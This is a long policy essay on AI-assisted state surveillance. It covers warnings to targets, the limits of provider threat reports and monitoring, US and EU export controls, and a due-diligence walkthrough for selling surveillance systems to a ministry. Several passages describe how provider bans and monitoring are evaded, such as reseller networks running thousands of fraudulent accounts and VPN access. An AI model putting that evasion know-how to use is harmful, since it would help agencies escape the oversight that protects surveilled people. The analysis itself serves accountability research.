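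The Citizen Lab researchers recommend community-level notice, in languages and formats the recipients understand. The provider could, for example, tell a Uyghur organisation that an operator has been looking for people with financial problems and relatives in Xinjiang. Members could then be wary of unexpected offers of paid work, even if the provider can't identify everyone the operator profiled. Community notice is more practical than individual notice when a single office produces thousands of investigations a month.

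Individual warnings still make sense for people in immediate danger, or for prominent targets such as members of the European Parliament, whom a provider can easily contact. For the 10 citizens named in the Chinese police guidance, a message from a foreign AI company could draw more police attention. A trusted intermediary may know a safer way to contact them or advise against trying.

False warnings also do harm. Suppose each of the 244 accounts left after the review in the first example held files on 50 people. Warning everyone would reach 7,200 real targets and frighten 5,000 people whom no state was watching. Providers should therefore usually wait for a human investigation before warning anyone. But if a file concerns a march next week, the organisers would probably want even an uncertain warning.

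Anthropic's report gives the public some notice by describing the groups and events that operators targeted. But it appeared in September, after the operations it covers, and its surveillance chapter does not mention private warnings to the people in the files. By 8 November, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI to the Citizen Lab proposals. Any of these companies could still have warned people privately without announcing it.

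### Why published cases give no detection rate

Threat reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate, which is the share of a service's state surveillance users that the provider finds. Companies publish only a selection of the cases they find, and nobody knows how many they miss. Six published operations could be most of what happened on a service or a tiny part of it.

A rise in published cases could likewise reflect better detection or a decision to publish more. Companies also categorize cases differently. The Citizen Lab researchers think OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI may encounter similar operations, but there are no standard reports to compare.

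Published cases probably underrepresent misuse by governments of countries where Anthropic's service is available. Users in China and Iran break Anthropic's regional rules as soon as they log in, which gives investigators an extra reason to look at them. Investigators don't have that reason to look at a police officer in a country where the service is available.

A random audit would not solve the problem, because state users are so rare. In the hypothetical service with 200 state users among 10 million accounts, a sample of 100,000 accounts would contain about two of them. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of nearly 100,000 other people to find them, and two cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

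Providers could roughly estimate how much misuse their monitoring catches by having testers imitate surveillance operations and counting how many the system flags. This test shows how well the system detects known methods, though real operators may behave differently.

A provider could also compare its own findings with outside tips. Suppose its investigators have found 60 surveillance accounts, and journalists and other companies identify 20, five of which are among the 60. The overlap suggests that the provider finds about a quarter of such accounts (5 ÷ 20), which would put the total at around 240 (60 ÷ 0.25). This assumes that the two sides find accounts independently. If both mostly catch careless users, the overlap will be too large and the provider will overestimate its detection rate.

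Threat reports are still good evidence that particular uses occurred. They show which tasks officials gave to a model, what the safeguards missed and how an operation worked. Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards failed are especially useful, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. A regulator judging a provider's monitoring would also need the number of flags, confirmed cases, mistaken bans and banned users who returned, and the time from an account's first violation to its ban.

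### The privacy cost of watching everyone

The provider in the example has to scan the conversations of 10 million people to find 200 state users. By OHCHR's standard, this scanning affects those people's privacy even if nobody reads the results. OHCHR's conditions for surveillance apply to states, but a government could demand a company's monitoring records, and some of the people in them may be that government's critics.

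Providers can reduce how much of users' conversations their staff read. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio removes private details, reports only groups above a minimum size and gives employees no access to the original conversations. It describes using Clio to study broad patterns, never a particular customer's behaviour. These rules protect ordinary users, but the minimum group size can also hide an intelligence office with five accounts. To stop such an office, someone eventually has to look at individual accounts.

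The account summaries are more intrusive because they bring together what a person asked over weeks or months. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original text, and that only its safeguards team uses the system. Reading a summary and a few cited exchanges exposes less than reading everything, but it can still reveal an illness, a source's name or a plan to leave the country. A customer has no obvious way to know that someone has read them.

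Mistakes disproportionately affect people who study or resist repression, because they handle the same names, terms and documents as the agencies. A researcher who translates a leaked police manual may look like the officer who wrote it. Providers should have a person review serious flags before a ban, offer an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and delete summaries that turn out to be harmless. Even with these protections, a human rights group that holds statements from witnesses in danger may be safer running a model on its own machines.

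## What export controls can stop

Refusals and monitoring depend on a provider that runs the model. When an agency runs its own system, other governments can still try to use export controls to keep it from getting the parts. A repressive buyer may need four things from abroad: cameras, chips, model files and remote access to computers. The controls cover these very unevenly, partly because most of the US rules are meant to slow China's armed forces and AI companies, not to protect people from their own police.

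### Lists of barred buyers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and public bodies. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export law needs a licence. For many of the listed organisations, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses the licence.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases the decision on criminal charges that Huawei broke US sanctions on Iran, not on its Safe City surveillance business. BIS later added 46 more affiliates.

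A second BIS listing, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (October 2019), names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies. The companies include the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech recognition company iFlytek. BIS found that all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

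Both listings restrict what these companies can buy from the United States, but not what they sell. Hikvision therefore needs no US licence to sell cameras to Kenya unless US law covers the cameras themselves.

A list of names also misses new subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

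### Lists of controlled goods

Other controls apply to particular products. US exporters need a licence to send "crime control" equipment, such as fingerprint analysers, to most countries, and officials consider the buyer's human rights record. Congress also suspended licences for this equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. But the crime control list reflects older police work and does not include ordinary cameras, hard drives and servers. In July 2024 BIS proposed adding face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance.

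The EU's list covers more of the equipment for intercepting communications. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), it includes:

- equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic
- systems that analyse internet traffic on a national network and map who is in contact with whom
- systems for creating, controlling or delivering spyware.

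Export controls on interception tools date from 2012, after the Libyan government had shown how such tools could work on a mass scale. If a European company had supplied the interception equipment for a platform like Mali's Lakana 360, it would probably have needed a licence. The consultant in Bamako who built the software on top of that equipment would not have needed one, because export controls generally don't cover ordinary database and web code.

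### Rules that follow US technology abroad

US export controls can also cover products made in other countries, in some cases because of the US parts they contain. A foreign product is generally covered if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is being shipped to one of a few heavily sanctioned destinations. A $200 video recorder with $40 of such parts is at 20%, so it usually isn't covered.

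US export controls also reach foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. It covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or machines, even if they contain no US parts, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence. BIS applied a version of this rule to Huawei in 2020. In 2023 the US company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei without licences. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei, so the rule cut off some trade, but Seagate kept selling for about a year.

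### A catch-all for expected abuse

Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, can cover surveillance products that are not on any control list. If an authority tells an exporter that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that already knows of such an intended use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

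Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell face search software to a foreign interior ministry. Under the Council's guidelines it would ask:

1. Did the developers design the product mainly for covert surveillance? It may have other uses, but covert surveillance must have been the main purpose.
2. Is the surveillance covert? It can be, even in a public square, if police use the footage for something other than what passers-by have been told.
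3. Does the product monitor, extract, collect or analyse data from information or telecommunications systems? Software that searches stored video may well do so, but a camera that only films the street does not.
4. Does the company know that the ministry intends to misuse it? A theoretical risk is not enough, but the company must have looked into the buyer. Warning signs include earlier misuse of a similar product and close ties to a government with a record of repression.

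The last question gives exporters a reason not to learn too much. The guidelines are meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to investigate, but the guidelines are not legally binding, according to *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. An authority would also find it hard to prove what a company knew about a foreign ministry's plans.

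General-purpose models usually don't meet the first condition of Article 5, because their developers didn't design them mainly for surveillance. A finished police platform that contains such a model could meet it. Article 5 is therefore much better suited to controlling the vendors of these platforms than the companies that make the models.

Few exporters outside the EU face a similar catch-all. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, another law firm's summary, says that the UK has not adopted it and that US controls cover only listed items.

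### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act does little to fill these gaps. It bans some surveillance uses, including face databases built by indiscriminate scraping and crime prediction based solely on profiling, but only for systems sold or used in the EU. A European company that sells a banned system only to a police force outside the EU does not place it on the EU market, so only export law could stop the sale.

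The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers ordinary policing and systems that serve both policing and national security.

The EU AI Act might matter for exiles because it covers providers and users outside the EU if a system's output is used inside it. It could conceivably cover a foreign agency's AI-written file on a dissident in Berlin if the agency's agents act on the file there. But the agency would probably claim the national security exemption, and no European regulator could inspect its computers.

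### How the rules apply to the four needs

| What the buyer needs | What the controls can reach | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | US parts for listed Chinese makers; perhaps a complete European system with analysis software | Finished Chinese cameras sold to other countries |
| Chips | Advanced chips for China and other embargoed countries, and for some countries where smuggling is a risk | Chinese or older chips, smuggled chips |
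| Model files | Unpublished weights sent to a listed buyer | Open-weight models |
| Remote access | Large data centres abroad that serve companies from embargoed countries | Small rentals, and customers from most other countries |

### Cameras

A US listing affects a ministry buying Hikvision cameras only if Hikvision cannot replace the US parts. Its revenue growth suggests that it mostly could, and shows that the listing did not cripple the company. According to its annual reports, revenue rose 60%, from about 57.7 billion yuan in 2019, the year of the listing, to about 92.5 billion in 2024. Revenue might have grown faster without the listing, and much of Hikvision's business is in China, so these figures do not measure sales to repressive governments.

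Huawei fared worse. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mainly because it had sold one of its phone brands and could not get advanced chips for the others. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to the 2020 peak of 891 billion. Neither company's listing seems to deter Chinese lenders, given the China Eximbank loan tied to such equipment.

Restrictions on a buyer can also lead it to buy from another supplier. In Zimbabwe, which was under targeted US sanctions, Western companies faced legal and reputational risks if they sold to the government, and Feldstein found that Chinese companies eagerly took their place.

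These governments buy from other countries as well as China. The former head of Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency told Feldstein that the agency had bought technology from Israel, Italy, Germany, the United States and China. An agency with that many suppliers can lose one without much trouble, so a control works far better when several exporting countries apply it together.

### Chips

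China-based companies have needed US licences for advanced AI chips for several years. Since November 2023 the requirement has also applied to their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS issued the guidance in May 2026 because exporters had asked whether it was still enforcing the requirement. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed this.

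In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials review license applications case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming denial.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000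 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Smuggling raises the price of chips, which matters much more to a company that trains models than to an agency that only runs them. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and smugglers charge 50% more (both figures are invented). A developer that needs 50,000 chips would pay an extra $750 million. A police agency that needs 16 to run an open-weight model would pay an extra $240,000, or about 0.1% of the $219 million that Kenya has spent on face recognition and car tracking.

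Chip controls might still limit surveillance indirectly by slowing the Chinese companies that develop open-weight models. A police bureau would then wait longer for a better model, but it doesn't need one for routine tasks.

### Model files

The US government briefly planned to control model weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the files private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

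Even if the rule had survived, it would have done little about the local systems used for surveillance. US export law generally does not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, and EU law has a similar exception. These exceptions protect ordinary publishing and research. They are also practical, because a licence requires an exporter who knows the customer, and the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn who downloaded it.

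The United States could require a licence before a domestic company publishes a powerful model. This would reduce future releases from US developers, but it would also considerably harm researchers, small companies and human rights groups. It would not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are currently the best.

Private weights are easier to control because their owners already guard them, and the Entity List would require a US provider to get a licence before giving its weights to Huawei. But the state users in the documented cases opened accounts or downloaded publicly available models, so they didn't need a provider's private weights.

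### Renting computing power abroad

Controls on chip shipments can miss rentals, because the renter never takes possession of the chip. A Chinese company that cannot import enough advanced chips may rent them in a Malaysian data centre and receive only the results. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will give access to a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or Sudan. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS decides on licences case by case.

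"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to linked data centres as a whole, to stop customers from splitting a large job among them.

A surveillance office can do a lot below that limit. Suppose an office compiles 3,000 files a month and each file requires a model to process a million tokens, for a total of 3 billion tokens a month. If one eight-chip server processes 5,000 tokens a second, it can handle about 13 billion in a 30-day month, more than four times what the office needs.

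Kenya and Uganda are not under a US arms embargo, so the rule does not limit their agencies' access, even above the threshold. The rule covers chips sent to data centres abroad and does not seem to apply to a chatbot that runs in the United States. An officer in China who opens a Claude account through a VPN therefore breaks Anthropic's terms, but probably not this rule.

In its rule, BIS says it wants to prevent weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation that threaten US national security. A government agency that watches only its own citizens would not obviously fall within that purpose, even if it used enough computing power to need a licence.

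### Providers' own regional bans

Export law leaves access to hosted models largely unrestricted, so providers' own restrictions matter more. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It can close an account without a change in the law, but only a government can search an office or prosecute someone who returns after being banned.

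Such a ban can be evaded on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted its answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

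The laboratories bought access from commercial resellers that spread requests across many accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those from other customers. Anthropic linked each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, partly through IP addresses and request data. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

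None of this was surveillance, although DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. But a police office can buy from the same resellers and needs far fewer accounts. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account. An office making 30 requests a day would take just over three weeks to send that many from a single account, and its traffic would be much less conspicuous.

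Anthropic argues that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, strengthens the case for chip controls because laboratories need advanced chips to collect and use those answers on a large scale. This is plausible, but Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has long supported the controls. Its evidence also suggests that a company can lose much of the benefit of keeping its weights private if competitors can train on its model's answers.

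Regional bans also shut out people the state is watching. A Chinese lawyer who wants help with a complaint against the police cannot legitimately open a Claude account from home. State offices have got around the ban, while an ordinary person who uses a VPN to do so takes a legal risk. But if a provider lifted the ban, it would lose an easy reason to investigate and close accounts. As a better compromise, it might offer vetted access to civil society groups through organisations abroad, although vetting would create a list of users that could endanger them if it leaked.

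### How American technology reached Chinese police

In a September 2025 investigation based on leaked emails, internal documents and procurement records, the Associated Press (AP) found that US companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM, for example, had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system. The companies that responded to AP said they had complied with the law, including export controls.

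That defence, if true, is a serious criticism of the controls. Much of the technology was general-purpose, such as servers, storage and data analysis software, and many sales came before the 2019 listings. AP reported the following month that five successive US administrations had allowed, and sometimes actively helped, American companies to sell to Chinese police and surveillance firms. In those cases the government had chosen not to stop the sales, so the controls had not failed to catch the sellers.

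BIS can approve many applications even under a presumption of denial, so an entry on the list may have much less effect than its wording suggests. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei, according to figures released by a congressional committee. The 113 licences were worth $61 billion, although suppliers do not always ship everything a licence allows. BIS was more willing to approve goods unrelated to 5G networks, so the figures don't show how it treated surveillance equipment.

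Licence refusals are also an incomplete measure of what controls prevent. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, and a buyer may choose a Chinese product from the start. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know which projects went ahead with other parts, how late they were and how well they worked, information that company revenues and licence totals don't provide.

### Are the controls worth their costs?

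Supporters can reasonably argue that an imperfect control is still useful. If it delays a phone surveillance platform by a year and an election falls in that year, people can organise with less risk. A licence application also requires the seller to identify the buyer and the intended use, so officials can ask questions before the equipment leaves. They can attach conditions, such as requiring the seller to stop software updates if the buyer misuses the system. These conditions work best when the buyer depends on the seller for years.

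Critics of export controls have strong evidence that buyers turn to other suppliers. The new supplier may also be worse for the people under surveillance, if it asks fewer questions and no court or journalist in its home country can examine the deal. After the switch, the original supplier's government has less influence over how the buyer uses the system. Companies in a country under export controls also have good reason to develop their own parts, which makes later controls less effective.

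Export controls also burden lawful users. Under the November 2026 rule, a Brazilian cloud company needs a licence for advanced chips, while a US-owned competitor in Brazil can get them without one if the exporter reports the transaction. Hospitals and newspapers that want to keep their data with a Brazilian company may have to wait longer or pay more, even though Brazil is on the list because of smuggling, not because of anything its police did.

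Feldstein also proposed that the United States finance digital infrastructure, to help other suppliers compete with Chinese ones, and fund digital rights organisations. Cheaper competitors would give price-conscious buyers such as Ghana and Botswana an alternative, but they would do little to stop a ministry that wants a system without safeguards from buying one.

Controls are easiest to defend for specialised products with few suppliers, such as interception equipment and spyware, where the harm is serious and few lawful customers lose anything. Governments can also control bulk sales of advanced chips, but this mainly restricts the training of large models. For cameras, the most useful step would be for more exporting countries to adopt a rule like the EU's Article 5 and apply it to complete systems, including analysis software and maintenance. Such a rule would reach the vendors behind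 most Safe Cities only if China adopted it too, and China has little reason to do so.

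## Judging a proposed deployment

Most sales of surveillance software need no export licence. That leaves the seller, the model's provider and the buyer's procurement office to decide whether a deal should go ahead. An invented case can show how they might do it. An interior ministry in a country with weak courts wants software that searches the video from 2,000 street cameras by description, and a language model that drafts files on suspects. It is buying both through a local contractor, which offers three versions:

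- Hosted accounts: the contractor sends requests to a provider's model through its own account.
- Cloud tenancy: the ministry rents space for the model from a cloud company.
- On-premises: an open-weight model runs on the ministry's own servers.

### What sellers and providers owe

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every company, from a model provider to a contractor with ten employees, but create no new law. Under the principles, a company that contributes to an abuse should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the abuser does, to reduce the remaining harm. A company whose product is linked to an abuse it did not contribute to should also use any leverage it has. If it has none and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account whether leaving would itself hurt people.

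In the ministry's case, the contractor would contribute to any abuse because it builds the system for this customer. A provider would also contribute if it learned what the files were for and kept the account open. The developer of the open-weight model is at most linked to the harm and has almost no leverage once anyone can download the weights.

The US State Department's voluntary guidance of September 2020 is more specific. It covers selling foreign governments anything with surveillance capabilities, intended or not, so it can apply to a general-purpose model. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), a law firm's summary, lists the guidance's recommendations and the "red flags" that should make a seller look more closely.

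The department does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) referred exporters to it. But the guidance tells sellers to consult the department's annual human rights reports, which have become less useful. The Intercept's *Trump Orders State Department to Overlook International Human Rights Abuses* (2025) reports that officials were told to leave out abuses such as restrictions on free elections and serious harassment of human rights groups. Freedom House warns that readers must now compile the evidence themselves, while many of the organisations that used to supply it have scaled back.

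The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published due diligence guidance for AI companies in February 2026. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the guidance useful but criticises it for failing to identify AI's many risks to people. The older American text is probably still the better guide for judging a surveillance sale.

### 1. Identify the final user and the legal authority

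The contractor is the formal customer, but the seller needs to know which officers will have logins. An interior ministry may run the criminal police, the border guards and a domestic intelligence service. Suppose the order names a criminal police department with 60 investigators and asks for 400 accounts. The State Department guidance treats signs of unstated users as a red flag, and the 340 extra accounts are such a sign. The seller should also ask whether the ministry will pass any of the work to another company.

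Each function needs its own legal basis. The contractor cites a police act that lets the ministry "maintain public order". The act does not specify which offences allow officers to search stored video or compile a file, or which people they may target, so it is too vague to pass the human rights test.

The seller should then ask how often judges refuse police requests. In this country, judges approved all 900 last year. Approval is probably a formality, because the president can dismiss these judges, though the police could also have brought only strong cases.

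Under the guidance, the seller has to weigh red flags together, and a single flag does not automatically end a deal. A company that needs a US licence cannot ignore red flags, because the Bureau of Industry and Security tells applicants that they may not "self-blind" by disregarding information that reaches them in the normal course of business.

### 2. Place the deployment in a context

One purchase can fall into several of the five deployment contexts. The cameras and the search software count as a vendor-built city system in all three versions, and only the language model's context changes.

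This matters most for the hosted version. If the software analyses one frame a second from each of the 2,000 cameras, it processes about 173 million frames a day. Sending them all to a hosted model would be slow and expensive, so the contractor will probably run the search on local machines and send the provider only text and a few selected pictures. The provider would then see the file on a demonstrator but not the search that found her. A seller should therefore ask where each part runs, whatever the offer is called.

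### 3. List the data it can join

Footage becomes a file on a person only when software links it to other records. The seller therefore needs a list of every database the system will connect to, and of the details it will use to match records, such as a face or number plate.

In its specification, the ministry lists three registers: criminal records, wanted persons and vehicles. It also asks for an "open interface" to others. With that interface, the ministry could add the national identity photographs a month after delivery, and software bought to find wanted people could then identify almost anyone in a crowd.

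The seller should supply the three named connections and leave out the interface. The State Department guidance recommends removing such capabilities before a sale to a country that does not respect human rights. But another programmer could build the missing connection on the ministry's own servers, so leaving out the interface might only delay that connection.

### 4. Find who holds the logs and who can switch it off

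In the hosted version, the provider has the prompts and answers, the contractor knows which officer sent each prompt, and the ministry has the case records. An investigator would need all three to show that a particular officer compiled a file without a case. The provider can close the account, which would stop the drafting but not the video search.

In the cloud tenancy, the ministry controls the logs, and the cloud company sees little more than bills and usage totals. The company can disable the service, as Microsoft did for an Israeli military unit, but it may learn of the misuse only from journalists. On the ministry's own servers, the ministry controls both the logs and the ability to shut the system off.

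For this reason, the State Department guidance recommends cloud access over installation on the customer's premises, and expiring licence keys over permanent ones. An expired key could disable the contractor's search program, but not the open-weight model. It would also stop the police from using the program to search for a kidnapped child, so a seller may hesitate to let a key expire, and the ministry can rely on that hesitation.

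### 5. Ask what each safeguard would notice

The best way to test the safeguards is to follow one specific misuse through the system. For example, an officer might search Saturday's footage for people carrying the opposition's yellow flag, match 30 of them to names, and have the model draft a file on each as a "public order suspect".

| Version | Refusals | Monitoring by the provider | Export licensing |
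|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted accounts | The drafting, if the prompt mentions the rally; not the video search | The 30 similar files, if someone reviews the contractor's account | Usually not access to the model; perhaps the sale of the search system, if it comes from the EU |
| Cloud tenancy | The drafting, unless the contract loosens the model's limits | A jump in usage, but not the reason for it unless the provider can read the logs | Perhaps the search system; rented computing only for very large customers from embargoed countries |
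| On-premises, open-weight model | Only what the contractor has not trained out | Nothing | Perhaps the search system and, in some countries, the chips; not the model files |

The model would probably comply with a prompt that contained only a name, four sightings and the standard template.

Monitoring could work better here than across a whole service, where a provider has to find a few state users among millions of accounts. Here the provider knows that the account serves an interior ministry, as long as the contractor has told it. If the ministry produces 50 files a day and each takes five minutes to review, one person can read them all in a little over four hours. The reviewer would still have to ask the contractor for an explanation, and the contractor has an incentive to keep the ministry as a customer.

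Licensing officials examine the sale, so they could block the system's delivery but would not see Saturday's search. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the product, the country, the user, the purpose and the risk of diversion. Since October 2020 it has also considered human rights for almost all listed products, but ordinary video software is not listed. The US government can also act suddenly against a hosted model, though that would be a blunt way to deal with one ministry. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Domino and Weedon write that an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access in June 2026, shortly after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

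A seller that gets a licence should not treat it as proof that the deployment is acceptable. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to countries likely to use them for repression. The buyers included authorities in Azerbaijan, which are known to have spied on journalists.

### 6. Refuse, accept with conditions, or accept

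A seller can accept a deployment without special conditions if the system can't practically be used to single out a named person, as with a transport ministry's system for counting lorries. Conditions make sense when someone outside the agency can check them and act on a breach. If no one can, the seller should refuse when the possible harm is severe. The Guiding Principles judge severity by how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Wrongful detention after a rally is severe by all three criteria.

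The seller should refuse the on-premises version because the courts are unlikely to stop an unlawful search, the provider cannot see one, and the contractor depends on the ministry for its income. The seller should also refuse the tenancy unless the ministry lets an outside auditor read the logs.

The hosted version could be acceptable if it were much narrower, with accounts only for the 60 investigators, access only to the three named databases, files only in registered criminal cases, and video search only by time, place and number plate. Detectives could then no longer search video by description, such as for a robber in a red jacket. The narrower version would also need the provider's agreement. OpenAI requires approval for police use, and Anthropic forbids customers to have Claude suggest whom to investigate, so the contractor should ask the provider before promising the ministry a hosted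 model.

The conditions belong in the contract, and a breach should leave evidence that an outsider can find. There is little public evidence on how effective such terms are. Apart from the warrant check that a developer removed in Mali, the failures in the table are inferred from how these systems work.

| Contract term | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A warrant number before each search | Officers reuse or invent numbers, or a programmer removes the check | Hundreds of searches under one number; numbers missing from the court's register; empty fields |
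| Logs the customer cannot alter | Officers share a login or use a second copy of the system that keeps no log | One account active day and night; footage leaving storage with no matching search |
| Outside audit | The ministry picks the auditor, the date or the sample | Postponed visits; test searches that the seller ran earlier are missing from the sample |
| Deletion dates | Copies survive in backups, exports and other databases | Storage keeps growing; old footage appears in a new file or in court |
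| Withdrawal of updates and support | The installed system keeps working, or another company maintains it | New functions appear after the cut-off; the ministry advertises a maintenance contract |

An auditor can check warrant numbers without watching any footage. If the log for March showed 600 searches under 12 numbers, with 430 under a warrant for one stolen car, the police would need to explain why one theft required so many searches. But if judges sign whatever the police send them, every number will be genuine. Requiring warrant numbers then prevents very little, though it leaves a record that a later government or a foreign court could use.

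Software can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, for each entry. Each calculation also includes the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone outside the ministry must receive the latest hash every day. Otherwise the ministry could rewrite the log and recalculate all the hashes.

Storage use can partly show whether footage is being deleted. 2,000 cameras recording at 2 megabits a second each fill about 43 terabytes a day, so with a 30-day limit the total should level off at around 1,300 terabytes. If the cloud company's bill shows 2,000 terabytes in the third month, the ministry is probably keeping footage too long or storing copies. This check wouldn't reveal whether the ministry is keeping files on suspects, because they take up very little space.

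Withdrawing support is probably the weakest of these terms, since Mali's platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

### 7. Set the events that reopen the decision

The Guiding Principles call for new assessments before major changes, when conditions shift (they give the example of rising social tensions), and at regular intervals. The seller should agree on the events and their consequences before signing, because it will have less influence once the ministry has the system. In this case, the list would include:

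- an election date, a state of emergency or a wave of protests
- a new database, a new police unit or a move to the ministry's own servers
- a sale of the contractor's business
- a credible complaint, or an audit that the ministry refuses or fails
- every licence renewal.

The State Department guidance recommends that, after a credible and serious complaint, the seller disable the product remotely or limit updates and support until it has investigated. It also recommends a secure channel for anonymous complaints. People rarely know that a file is kept on them, so the seller should publicise the channel to the contractor's staff and to defence lawyers, who may see the files in court.

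### If a less careful seller steps in

The contractor can respond to any refusal by saying that the ministry will buy from a company that asks no questions and leaves out the warrant field. This often happens, as it did when Zimbabwe turned to Chinese suppliers. The State Department also takes the point seriously and advises sellers in its guidance to consider whether other suppliers widely offer the product.

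Whether selling does less harm than refusing depends on how likely the buyer is to find another supplier, how long that takes, and how much misuse the careful seller's conditions prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refused ministry has an 80% chance of finding another supplier after a year's delay. Over five years, refusal leads on average to 38.4 months of use without safeguards (0.8 × 48), while a sale leads to 60 months of use with them. The conditions would have to prevent more than 36% of the misuse for the sale to do less harm. If the ministry is certain to find another supplier and needs only a month, the conditions would have to prevent just under 2%.

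The contractor therefore has to show both that a rival exists and that the conditions work. The second is very hard to show for the on-premises version, because the ministry can remove almost any condition. A higher price from the rival would also limit the damage. If the rival charges 30% more, the budget for 2,000 cameras buys about 1,540.

The calculation leaves out the seller's own responsibility. The seller is still responsible for the sale even if someone else would have made it. The Guiding Principles describe the usual standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law as knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. Due diligence can help a company show that it took every reasonable step. But if the company found red flags and sold anyway, its due diligence records could show that it acted knowingly.

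Victims now have fewer ways to sue in the United States. Falun Gong practitioners accused Cisco of building software that helped Chinese authorities find and torture them. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that neither federal law they sued under allows civil suits for aiding and abetting (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026). In *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) argues that the decision frees American companies to help repressive governments. Scheffer, who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, adds that they can still try state and foreign courts.

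The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)* describes a French case in which a surveillance company and its executives face charges of complicity in torture. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges in November 2022.

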